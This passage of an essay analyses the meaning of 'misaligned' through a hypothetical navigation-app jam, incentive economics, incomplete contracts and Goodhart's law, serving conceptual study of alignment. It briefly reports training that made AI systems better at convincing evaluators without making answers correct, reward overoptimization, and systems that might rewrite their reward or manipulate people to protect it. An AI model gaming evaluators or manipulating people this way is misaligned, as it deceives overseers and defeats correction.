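If any process with bad results can be misaligned, the word may end up covering every fault in every program. A participant in an online AI safety discussion invented an incident report to make this point. In the report, a company releases four changes to its navigation app. The app now slightly prefers routes with fewer turns, learns about collisions from social media and its users, steers drivers away from expected congestion more aggressively, and shows fewer alternative routes. Tests on past and simulated traffic look good, and most users like each change individually.

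Then seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road leading away from a ski resort. The shortest way around them is a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. The app limits the diversions for each collision to what the county road can carry, but it never adds up the diversions for different collisions, so it can send up to 2,800 vehicles an hour there. Over two hours it diverts 5,000 vehicles onto a road that can carry 800 in that time. The road has no cell reception, so the app doesn't detect the jam and keeps sending more. The line of cars reaches 14 miles, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

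Most programmers would say the app had a bug, but it was also misaligned if alignment means producing good outcomes. The behavioral wording in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems to include the app as well, because nobody intended the jam and the app would do the same thing the next time several collisions happened close together. The app also fits the glossary's separate entry for "malfunction", a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended.

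One person in the discussion suggested that the problem lay in how developers test and understand their systems, and the report's inventor then asked whether the company had a "poor alignment posture" toward its software. This broadens "misaligned" even further, since the word could then apply to any company that skips a test, even if its product works perfectly.

The motivational view separates bugs from misalignment by what the system is trying to do. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment*, which uses that view, classifies a house price estimator that causes large financial losses as a failure of competence, because the estimator is trying to predict prices accurately. People who hold the process reading can't use this test, so they need another way to make the distinction.

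### A stricter version

The best way to repair the view is to require more than a bad result. On the stricter version, a process is misaligned with a target if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a stable objective, meaning a measure that it keeps pushing up as circumstances change.
2. It puts real pressure on the world, so that it reaches high-scoring states from many starting points and returns to them after disturbances.
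3. The damage to the target follows from the objective, so that a process which pursued the same objective more accurately would do at least as much damage.

The retrained feed meets all three. It keeps pushing up the weighted score, it recovers from a fault overnight, and it puts the insulting post first because its estimate is more accurate. An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also fits well. Training AI systems on feedback about their answers made them better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate, and more of the same training would be unlikely to help.

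The navigation app meets the first two conditions but not the last. If it had added up its diversions, it would have served its own objective of short journeys better, and the drivers would have got home. A version that works exactly as designed could save 300 drivers two minutes each by sending them down a village street where children walk to school. A better traffic model would find that street sooner and send more cars down it. This version would be misaligned with the villagers.

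The last condition also has to cover some kinds of neglect. The contractor the city pays per filled pothole doesn't make the deep holes deeper, but filling the easy ones uses up time the deep ones need. A chess program doesn't feed the hungry, but playing better chess takes nothing from them, so the program isn't misaligned with them.

But the repaired view excludes teeth, typewriters and car wheels, which fail the first condition because they don't have objectives. The view started from the fact that people call such things misaligned, yet its best version uses the word in a technical sense that doesn't cover them. People who adopt this version can still argue that the technical sense picks out something important, but they can't cite the dictionary as proof that it is what the word means.

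### Cases it still gets wrong

This view counts some things as misaligned that almost nobody would call misaligned, such as a tree that shades a neighbor's vegetable garden. The tree meets every condition because it keeps growing toward its full size, replaces any branch the gardener cuts off, and would cast more shade if it grew better. A defender could reply that the tree is misaligned with the gardener but that this is rarely worth mentioning. Dovetail regards agents as a special type of optimization process that seems particularly dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring about changes. People could apply the word "misaligned" to all optimization processes and still worry most about agents.

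Another reply adds the condition that the process must be supposed to serve the target. That excludes the tree, since nobody planted it for the vegetables. But the feed is then misaligned with the user only if it is supposed to serve her, and its owners might say they built it to sell advertising. Nothing in the process itself can settle this, so someone outside it has to supply the standard. *Order-theoretic optimization*, also from Dovetail, warns that an optimizing system may contain no optimizer, and therefore "no one" to say which states are better or worse.

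The stricter version also excludes some things that people would want to call misaligned. Suppose a new ranker's objective is to sell a useless diet pill, but its predictions on launch day are hardly better than chance. It puts almost no pressure on anything, so it isn't misaligned yet, or only very slightly if pressure is a matter of degree. It becomes misaligned as it learns. An engineer reviewing it before launch would want to call it misaligned right away, while the objective is still easy to change. The motivational view has no such delay for people, so Felix, who ranks posts for his bonus, is misaligned on his first day, however bad he is at the job.

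The hardest problem is deciding what the objective is. The navigation app seemed to have a bug because it failed at its objective of short journeys. But the app acts on *predicted* travel times, and because the county road had no reception, those stayed low while the real journeys got longer. If the objective is a low predicted time, the app achieved it, and a more thorough search for such routes could have sent even more cars into the snow, so the same jam counts as misalignment. The choice of objective makes no difference for the two posts, since A gets more clicks and comments than B both in the predictions and in fact. For the app, the verdict depends on whether people call the predicted or the real travel time its objective, and the code contains only the predicted one.

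## Misaligned incentives in economics and mechanism design

Organizational researchers called incentives misaligned more than a decade before "alignment" became the usual name for a problem in AI. Their usage is a closer precedent for calling a feed misaligned than the word's use for crooked teeth or worn typewriters. An incentive scheme is often just a formula, like the weighted sum in a ranker, and nobody thinks the formula wants anything. But a scheme works by changing what people choose to do, so the precedent helps only if a feed or a training run contains something that responds to incentives in a similar way.

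### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The idea of misaligned incentives predates the phrase. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, summarizes its argument as "you get what you pay for". Kerr's examples included politicians, soldiers, doctors, professors and the directors of orphanages. He thought organizations rewarded the wrong behavior mainly because people are fascinated by simple numerical standards and because some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. Gibbons adds later cases, such as the Sears repair shops where mechanics earned more by talking customers into unnecessary work.

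Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it may then make sense to reward one and hope for the other. If so, a gap between what an organization rewards and what its leaders say they want doesn't prove that the reward is a mistake.

Others used the term "perverse incentives" for what Kerr called "folly." Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, used it in 2001 when he argued that bad incentives cause at least as much information insecurity as bad technology does. An early dated use of "misaligned incentives" is in a May 2003 article from the American Academy of Family Physicians about US health care. According to the article, insurers also have no incentive to invest in members' future health, because members keep changing plans. The phrase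 may well be older. By 2006 Anderson was using it too, as a section heading in *The Economics of Information Security*, written with Moore.

In the United States, when a customer disputed a card transaction, the bank had to give a refund or show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting their cash machines were secure, so any customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud than American banks. Anderson and Moore think the staff became lazy and careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The fault was in a rule that left customers with losses only the banks could prevent. The cash machines had no goals, and the staff's goals were probably much like those of bank staff anywhere.

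### Rules for people with wants of their own

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs such rules, has a more precise term, incentive compatibility. A mechanism takes messages from its participants, such as bids or votes, and turns them into an outcome. It is incentive compatible, roughly, if each participant does best by behaving as the designer needs them to, for instance by reporting honestly what something is worth to them. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the subject credits Leonid Hurwicz with introducing the idea in 1972.

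Suppose Ana would pay up to 100 for a painting and Ben up to 80, and the seller asks both for sealed bids. If the winner pays her own bid, Ana does better by bidding 85 than by bidding 100, so the rule rewards her for understating what the painting is worth to her. The seller could instead charge the winner the second-highest bid. Ana would then pay 80 with any winning bid, and bidding below 80 would lose her a painting she values at 20 more than its price, so she can't gain by bidding anything other than 100.

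Incentive compatibility is a property of the rule, and the second-price rule doesn't need goals to have it. But whether a rule has this property depends partly on the people who use it. If Ben dislikes Ana enough to enjoy making her overpay, he may bid 99 instead of his true value under the same rule. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Leonid Hurwicz, Eric S. Maskin and Roger B. Myerson* (2007) describes mechanism design as a framework for analyzing markets, firms and many other institutions, so economists can apply the idea to a whole organization without first deciding whether it is an agent.

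### A teacher with two tasks

Principal-agent theory studies a narrower situation, in which a principal hires somebody, here called the agent, to do something the principal can't fully observe. The classic model is mostly about risk. A salesperson's results depend partly on luck, so a large bonus encourages hard work but also makes their income unpredictable, and the best contract is a compromise. Gibbons admits to his "continuing embarrassment" that this model can't even represent the problem in Kerr's title, rewarding A while hoping for B, because it assumes that pay can depend on everything the principal cares about apart from wages.

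A later model separates the two. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit it to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, who published it in 1994. Take a teacher who can put effort a₁ into practicing for a standardized test and effort a₂ into teaching students to write. Her work is worth y to the school, but no contract can depend on y, because no court could check it. The contract has to use a measure p, such as the students' test results:

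y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ = f·a

p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ = g·a

The numbers in f give the true value of each kind of effort, and those in g give how much each adds to the measure. The school pays the teacher s + bp, a salary s plus a bonus b for each point of p. The teacher's disutility from effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), or ½‖a‖², so each extra hour is more tiring than the one before. Luck affects both y and p in the full model, but it averages out if neither side minds risk.

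The teacher chooses a to make s + b(g·a) − ½‖a‖² as large as possible. A little more effort on a task brings in b times that task's number in g, and it costs her an amount equal to the effort she is already putting in. She stops when these are equal:

a = bg

Her choice doesn't depend on f. She may know what good teaching is, but in this model she acts only on what the measure counts.

To judge the contract, add up what both sides get. Wages cancel out, since the teacher receives what the school pays, and the total surplus is f·a − ½‖a‖². With a = bg this becomes b(f·g) − ½b²‖g‖², which is largest when

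b* = (f·g)/‖g‖² = (‖f‖/‖g‖) cos θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. The surplus is then ½‖f‖²cos²θ. If the school could simply choose the teacher's effort, the best choice would be a = f, with a surplus of ½‖f‖². So the best bonus on this measure obtains a share cos²θ of the best possible surplus.

Suppose writing matters slightly more than test practice, with f = (3, 4), and the test measures only practice, with g = (1, 0). The best bonus is 3. The teacher then chooses (3, 0), which is worth 9 to the school and costs her 4.5, so the surplus is 4.5. The best possible effort, (3, 4), would be worth 25 and cost 12.5, for a surplus of 12.5. The school gets 36% of the possible surplus because cos θ is 0.6 and cos² θ is 0.36.

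| What the measure counts, g | cos θ | Best bonus b* | Teacher's effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | (3, 0) | 4.5 |
| (10, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | (3, 0) | 4.5 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 0.5 | (3, 4) | 12.5 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Gibbons calls the two parts of the formula scaling and alignment. Scaling is the ratio ‖f‖/‖g‖, and it is easy to adjust for. If a test is marked out of ten times as many points, the bonus should be one-tenth the size, and nothing else changes. Alignment is cos θ, and no bonus can improve it. The paper, dated February 2001, thus gave "alignment" an exact meaning, as something a performance measure can have more or less of.

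A school that sees poor results might decide that its bonus is too small. If it raises the bonus from 3 to 8, the teacher puts in (8, 0). Her effort is now worth 24 to the school but costs her 32, so the surplus is −8. Whatever the salary, at least one side is worse off than with no contract. The same is true of any bonus above 6. Raising the bonus strengthens the incentive but doesn't change how well the measure is aligned.

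Gibbons credits the economist George Baker with using this model to show that a good measure is one that encourages the right actions, not just one that rises and falls with what people care about. A company's yearly earnings and its stock price may move together because a boom lifts both, but managers who get bonuses for earnings can still neglect the company's long-term future. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes measures by two separate quantities, distortion and risk, and treats many problems in designing contracts as tradeoffs between them.

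The cos²θ result also depends on the effort costs of the person responding to the incentive. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* generalizes the index to other kinds of effort cost and stresses that the original version is specific to its context. Suppose teaching writing is so tiring that effort on it costs 2a₂² instead of ½a₂². The school would then want only one unit of it, and the best possible surplus would fall to 6.5. The same test and bonus would still produce 4.5, which is now 69% of the best possible figure. The test would therefore be a better basis for pay, even though neither the test nor the value of good writing had changed.

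### When any bonus is too much

In this model, a small bonus always helps if f and g point in roughly the same direction, because the teacher does nothing without a bonus and practicing for the test doesn't make teaching writing any harder. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) drops both assumptions. It begins with the argument over paying teachers for test scores, in which opponents feared that teachers would sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and writing skills. Its main point is that incentive pay directs attention as well as encouraging work, so if two tasks compete for the same hours, rewarding one takes time from the other.

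They illustrate this with a home remodeling job. The homeowner can check whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if any one of the three is missing. The contractor is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them among the three, so the homeowner can pay that wage and ask him to balance them sensibly. If the contract adds even a tiny bonus for speed, the contractor has a reason to put every hour into speed, which makes the job worthless even if it is finished on time. A fixed wage is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

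Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The first person can then have strong incentives, because they have no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. This division isn't possible when one decision affects both kinds of task, as when a director splits a budget.

### What economists call misaligned

Economists and security researchers apply the word to several kinds of things. In the bank example it describes a rule about who pays for fraud. In Gibbons's model it describes a measure relative to the value the principal cares about. Anderson and Moore also apply it to pairs of interests. Hospital directors and insurance companies buy medical records systems, and their interests in managing accounts and controlling costs are "not well aligned" with patients' interest in privacy. Both sides here have goals, unlike a rule or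 a measure, and neither needs to be mistaken.

A contract as a whole can also go wrong in a way that alignment doesn't capture. The bonuses of 3 and 8 use the same badly aligned measure, but one contract produces some benefit and the other a loss. Calling both misaligned would hide that the loss-making contract can be greatly improved without changing the measure.

Test scores and liability rules don't have goals, so this usage counts against the claim that only something with goals can be misaligned, at least as a claim about how people use the word. A defender of the agent reading could answer that "misaligned measure" is shorthand for a measure that gives people, who do have goals, reason to do what the principal doesn't want. This is a fair description of the model, in which the angle between f and g affects the school only because a teacher wants to be paid. But on this answer, a measure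 can still literally be misaligned, as long as someone responds to it.

### Hiring a misaligned manager

Some economists do call people misaligned because of what they want. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) study a manager who divides an organization's resources between two purposes. The manager is misaligned if her preferred division differs from the organization's. They show that an organization can do better by hiring a misaligned manager.

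Take a hospital director who has to divide a budget between treatment, which is fairly easy to measure, and prevention, which is not. She knows more than the board about where money will do the most good this year. A bonus makes her act on this knowledge, but it also tempts her to put money where it will improve the figures. The board therefore attaches a strong bonus b₁ to treatment and a weak one, b₂, to prevention, which tilts her decisions toward treatment. If α is the share she would give to treatment without any bonus, and c is how strongly she dislikes departing from it, the share she gives to treatment averages

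α + (b₁ − b₂)/c

Suppose the board wants an even split and the bonuses are 0.6 and 0.1 with c = 5, so the tilt is 0.1. A director who shares the board's preference for 50% will spend 60% on treatment. One who prefers 40% will spend 50%, because her bias toward prevention cancels the bonuses' bias toward treatment.

The board could also remove the tilt by making both bonuses weak, but then the director would act less on what she knows. Raising the bonus for prevention would encourage her to improve the prevention figures without preventing much. If the director cares more about prevention than the board does, the board can keep the strong bonus where measurement is good. Such directors cost more, because the hospital has to compensate them for choices they dislike and other hospitals also want to hire them. An aligned director, who shares the board's priorities, is better when the measures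 are perfect or useless, or when the director has no private knowledge.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet use this to explain why some companies promise to protect the environment but hardly reward their executives for doing it. This may be sensible if the company has hired a chief executive who cares about the environment anyway, though critics call it window dressing. Their model also predicts that better measures of environmental performance would lead companies to hire managers who care less about the environment, since companies could rely more on rewards tied to those measures.

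Kerr's cases involve ordinary people and a faulty incentive scheme. This hospital's scheme is about as good as the available measures allow, and it works because the director's preferences differ from the board's. If the board insisted on a director who shared its preferences exactly, she would be aligned with the board, but the budget would move away from what the board wants. We therefore can't tell whether an organization serves its purpose by judging only one part of it. This matters for feeds too, because people often infer a product's alignment from the motives of the company's staff, or the other way around.

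### Who responds to a ranker

Felix, who ranked posts to earn his comment bonus, fits the teacher's model well because the user's later rating plays no part in his choice. When software ranks the posts, the model applies only if something else takes Felix's place.

A ranker's formula decides how many people see a post, and reach works much like pay for writers who want an audience. If comments carry a weight of 5, a writer has a reason to provoke them by insulting the user's home town. When X published its weights, one trade article presented them as posting strategies. If writers respond this way, the formula gives them misaligned incentives in the economists' sense, whether or not the ranker has goals.

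But this doesn't cover everything people dislike about feeds. A ranker that orders a closed collection of old films whose makers are all dead may still favor films that hold viewers' attention and leave them feeling worse. The films can't change in response to their ranking, so the ranker selects among them without creating any incentive. If it is misaligned with the viewer, the precedent from economics doesn't explain why.

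Cutting the teacher's bonus from 8 to 3 turned a loss into a gain because she worked less on the test. In the two-post ranker, dividing both weights by ten lowers the scores to 0.080 for A and 0.045 for B, but A still comes first. The order depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so the ranker has no counterpart to a bonus that is too strong. Economists' usual advice to weaken the incentive would not help with the ranker, though it could still work on the writers if the platform pays them for reach.

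Competition between tasks carries over much better. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor has limited hours, and a feed has limited places near the top. If the ranker fills them with posts like A, there is less room for posts like B. Because this displacement comes from limited space, it can occur without an agent that wants anything.

A model in training is closer to the teacher because its internal numbers do change in response to a reward. Suppose a program takes the teacher's place, starting at a = (0, 0) and repeatedly adjusting a to increase the same formula, b(g·a) − ½‖a‖². With a bonus of 3 and a step size of 0.5, it moves to (1.5, 0), (2.25, 0), and (2.625, 0), and ends up at (3, 0), just as she did. The derivation of a = bg requires only that something maximize this quantity, whether or not it wants to be paid.

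Other parts of the model lose their meaning when applied to the program, however. The school pays the salary s so that the teacher will take the job, but the program can't turn the job down. The teacher's cost of effort is exhaustion, while the program's is a penalty that an engineer wrote into the formula. With b = 8, the teacher's work was worth 24 but her cost of effort was 32, so the bonus was too large. If the program's penalty harms nobody, the school gets 24 instead of 9 and should prefer the larger bonus.

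The program damages the target only if the measure rewards at least one change that harms it. Suppose g = (1, −1), so that canceling writing lessons raises the test results by leaving more time for practice. With a bonus of 1, the program sets a to (1, −1), which is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and with a bonus of 8 the loss is 8. The reward conflicts with the school's interests, and the numbers in a respond to the reward with no person involved. But the program has no incentive in the ordinary sense, since an incentive appeals to something the recipient already wants.

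### Reward functions as contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the most developed comparison between the two fields. It starts from the ideal of a complete contract, which would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's aims, but it is almost never possible. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

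The reward functions that engineers write for AI systems have similar gaps, often for the same reasons. People can't think of every situation, and dealing with the ones they do think of takes time and money. A court can't enforce a term about something nobody can verify, and engineers can't put a value into a reward if they don't know how to make a system learn it. Contract writers and engineers may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to fill them later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are predictable and largely unavoidable, and mostly not the result of carelessness, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

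"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" acknowledges a difference between workers and AI systems. A worker has her own preferences and needs a reason to put the employer's interests first, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. The paper argues that the system and the designer can still conflict, because the system's goal comes from the reward function as written, which may differ from what the designer values. When it does, each tries to do well by a different standard, even at the other's expense. The paper calls such a system "weakly strategic" and reserves "strongly strategic" for one that might rewrite its own reward or manipulate people to protect it.

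This description fits the program that chose (1, −1), whose behavior follows the written reward exactly, but it doesn't show that the program has a stake in the outcome as a worker does. The term "weakly strategic" treats the written reward as the system's own goal, and Christiano warns against assuming that a system tries to do whatever its designers optimized it for. The two-post ranker fits the worker's role even less well, because it only applies a formula, as Ruth did with her sheet.

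Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give another reason to be careful with the comparison, although they offer it as advice to engineers. Suppose an employer promises a worker a sum for every box she carries across a room, and someone later puts a vase in her way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it. She may expect to have to pay for a broken vase or to lose her job, or she may just feel bad about breaking it. Courts, customs and her conscience fill the gap in the contract. A robot with the same reward knocks over a vase in its path because it responds only to the reward.

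A badly aligned contract may do less damage than the same formula would do in software, because the person working under it also responds to her conscience and her reputation. The teacher in the model chose a = bg only because the model left these out. A real teacher with a bonus for test scores might go on teaching writing. Nothing similar keeps the ranker from promoting post A unless somebody writes it into the formula.

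One remedy from economics is to sell the business to the agent. A manager who buys the firm keeps the profits, so she has a reason to attend to everything that affects them, including things no contract could list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what it would mean to "sell" Facebook to its news feed algorithm, and answer that engineers would have to work out how to give it the broad set of values that Facebook's users, advertisers and others care about. Selling to a manager saves the former owner from having to specify everything that affects profits, but with an algorithm someone would still have to decide whose values count and how to measure them.

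## The view that objective mismatch is a separate notion with its own mechanism

The economists' account doesn't cover the ranker of old films, which creates no incentives. People who hold the mismatch reading think that ranker can still go wrong in a way that deserves its own name, because the gap between objective and target is the same whoever or whatever does the ranking. Ruth, Felix and the two-post ranker all put post A first and serve the user badly. Felix also has a bad motive, but that is separate from the mismatch.

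### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy. His original version, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise whenever a certain kind of deposit grows. If it restricts those deposits, banks may offer something similar under another name, and the deposits will no longer predict prices.

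A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means what people are told to aim for, which is closer to an objective than to a target in the sense used so far.

Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, may be older than Goodhart's law. It says that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. When teachers drill students for a test, Goodhart's law predicts that the scores will become a worse guide to what the students know. Campbell's law also predicts that the drilling will distort the teaching, so the students may learn less of everything else. Only this loss of learning makes the case an objective mismatch, since a number that has merely become uninformative may harm nobody.

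### Rat tails and proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that these laws and many similar ones describe a single phenomenon, which they call proxy failure. Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials feared bubonic plague and paid rat catchers for each dead rat. The catchers delivered more and more corpses, but the number of rats in the sewers didn't seem to fall. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead offered everyone in the city one cent per tail. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, which could still breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the program ended, they released the worthless animals, and the city had more rats than ever.

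John and colleagues describe such cases with four terms. A regulator is anything that rewards or selects others to reach an apparent goal. The goal is the state the regulator seeks to bring about, the agents are whatever it rewards or selects, and the proxy is the output or property of the agents on which it bases its choices. "Agent" here is far broader than in the sense used so far, because an agent doesn't have to be conscious or even active. It can be a video, a website or an embryo. They describe in the same way stretches of DNA that spread through a genome at the organism's expense.

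John and colleagues use the opossum as one of their animal examples. In 1920, an observer saw 18 newborns reach their mother's pouch and compete for 13 teats. The mother in effect selects offspring by speed, and John and colleagues think newborns have responded by developing unusually strong forearms at the expense of the rest of the body.

| | Hanoi | Opossums | Two-post feed |
|---|---|---|---|
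| Regulator | Colonial government | Mother | Company, through its ranker |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Healthy offspring | Posts the user will rate highly |
| Agents | People who hand in tails | Newborns | Posts A and B |
| Proxy | Number of tails | Speed in reaching a teat | Weighted score |

They make three main claims:

1. A regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it.
2. Rewarding or selecting agents by the proxy creates a pressure that pushes the proxy and the goal apart.
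3. The two do move apart if nothing in the system counterbalances this pressure.

The first claim rests on practical limits. Officials couldn't count the rats in the sewers every week or foresee every way of obtaining a tail, but they still needed some way to decide whom to pay. The second requires that the proxy have consequences for the agents and that there be ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. Killing rats for their tails reduces the number of rats, but people can also get tails by farming rats, which increases it. If farming is easier, people will tend to shift toward it. The third claim allows that some proxies continue to track the goal. For instance, a firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to notice the problem.

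They conclude from these claims that proxy failure doesn't require intentions or awareness, which is the corollary that matters most for feeds. Unlike the people in Hanoi, newborn opossums don't know they are cheating. If strong forearms win teats, newborns that happen to have them survive more often, and the trait spreads. Similarly, if some posts happen to provoke comments, a ranker that selects by predicted comments will find those posts, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose.

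### Whose proxy fails in a feed

John and colleagues include social media among their examples, with the corporation as the regulator, videos as the agents, and clicks and time on the platform as the proxy. They suggest entertainment as the goal. But if a company mainly wants advertising revenue, clicks may serve that goal very well, and then its proxy hasn't failed. They accept this consequence and say that a claim of failure always refers to a goal at a particular level.

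John and colleagues also use the term "proxy appropriation" for cases where one party benefits from a proxy that fails another. Sweetness is the body's proxy for nutritious food, and artificial sweeteners provide sweetness without the nutrition, which is why people who want to lose weight buy them. They think some marketing does the same to consumers. In a commentary published with the article, Robertson and colleagues suggest how this could work in a feed. They treat a person's attention as a regulator whose goal is to notice what matters for her well-being. Signs of threat are its proxy, and the proxy fails when she attends to a threat that isn't real. The insult in post A could fit this description, in which case the company's proxy has worked even though the person's attention has failed her.

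Proxy failure is also narrower than objective mismatch. Kapeller and colleagues, in another commentary, point out that many proxies are bad from the start and don't get worse through use. Scientific publishers have profit margins of 20 to 40%, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without pay. Profit is therefore a misleading sign of how well these firms perform, whether or not pursuing it has made it more so. Similarly, if viewers' tastes don't change, the gap between watching time and satisfaction for the ranker of old films could be the same after ten years as on the first day.

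### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

A mathematical result shows how a mismatch can do damage without anyone's bad motives. Suppose a user's feed has ten units of space, with x units for entertaining posts and y for informative ones. She wants both, but each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. Her utility, a number that is higher the better things are for her, is

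U = ln x + ln y, with x + y = 10

The ranker's proxy counts only x.

| Entertaining, x | Informative, y | Utility, U |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the feed starts with too little entertainment, increasing the proxy helps the user at first, and her utility rises from 2.77 to 3.22 as x goes from 2 to 5. After that, every increase in the proxy makes her worse off. Her utility is about zero at x = 9.9, and it falls by roughly another 2.3 each time the space for informative posts shrinks to a tenth of its size, with no lower limit.

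Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens in a whole class of cases. They describe the world by L attributes, such as x and y, and make these assumptions:

- A person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Once resources run out, more of one thing therefore means less of another.
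- Each attribute has a floor that it can't fall below.
- A robot receives a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. It keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can get.

The theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteeing that the robot will eventually push the person's utility down to any level u or below, however low u is and whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Compact here means closed and bounded, so no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at u or above.

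To see why this condition matters, suppose the user's utility were simply x + y. She would be equally happy with any division of the ten units, so optimizing the proxy could fill all the space with entertainment without making her worse off. If she could keep trading one for the other at the same rate without limit, the set of acceptable states would be unbounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it is enough for each extra unit of an attribute to add less and less utility relative to the resources it uses. They also require that utility and resource use are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resources needed for an extra unit never approach zero. The logarithms behave this way, but the example isn't strictly an instance of the theorem, which assumes a utility function that is also defined for negative amounts, and the logarithms here are not.

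The lower limits on the attributes are just as important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but put only the first two in the proxy. Utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing a proxy that counts the first two equally gives about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The community is worse off, but the floor of zero limits how much utility can be lost.

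The model also leaves out the possibility that a user who finds nothing informative will close the app, and then she won't watch the entertaining posts either. Engagement with a real feed would therefore depend partly on y, even though y isn't in the formula. This would stop the feed well short of 9.99, though perhaps still well past 5.

The proof uses only the fact that the proxy ends up close to its maximum. It doesn't depend on motives, so it would apply equally to a robot that wanted to hurt the user, to a sorting program, and to Ruth if she had enough time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the result with other work on limiting how hard a system optimizes when its objective may be wrong.

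Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. One is to stop the robot from affecting the omitted attributes, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. In the example it is impossible, because any extra space for entertainment has to be taken from information. The other is for a person to keep changing the proxy so that it rewards whatever currently matters most. At (2, 8), a little more entertainment adds four times as much utility as a little more information, so the proxy should reward entertainment. At (5, 5) they matter equally, and the person should stop the robot. This remedy is guaranteed to help only if the robot doesn't waste what it takes from the other attributes and works slowly enough for the person to keep up. X often changes the weights in its ranker, but this would have the same benefit only if its staff chose the weights according to what users value.

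### Four ways for a measure to go wrong

The omitted attributes are only one source of trouble. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart effect.

In the **regressional** type, the measure equals what people care about plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the quality of posts and the error in their scores both follow a bell curve around zero, with the same spread. Posts that score 2 will have an average quality of 1, and posts that score 4 will have an average quality of 2. High-scoring posts are therefore worse than their scores suggest, but still better on average than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest type to deal with because statistics can correct for it. The correction gives a company a more realistic estimate of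 the quality of its top-scoring posts, but doesn't show which of them scored high because of error.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for extreme ones. For example, posts with twenty comments may generally be more interesting than posts with two, but most posts with twenty thousand are quarrels. *Embedded Agency* says this is harder to anticipate, because the relationship can break down suddenly when a system grows.

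In the **causal** case, two things are correlated, but raising one doesn't raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot whose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers need more words. If training rewards length, the answers get longer without getting better.

In the **adversarial** case, someone with other goals exploits the measure, as the rat farmers did. Writers who insult a town because comments bring them readers are another example.

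Only the adversarial type requires a second party with its own goals, which supports the claim that bad motives aren't necessary. But Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends." All four types therefore require somebody to have a goal that the proxy stands in for. This is easy to accept for a government or a company, but much harder for some of the regulators John and colleagues discuss.

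### What a peahen is after

John and colleagues count markets and animal populations as regulators. In their list, the market regulates companies by profit, and its goal is prosperity and well-being. Peahens regulate peacocks by the males' tails, and the goal is a fit mate. But buyers and sellers mostly want things for themselves, and a peahen presumably has no view about fitness.

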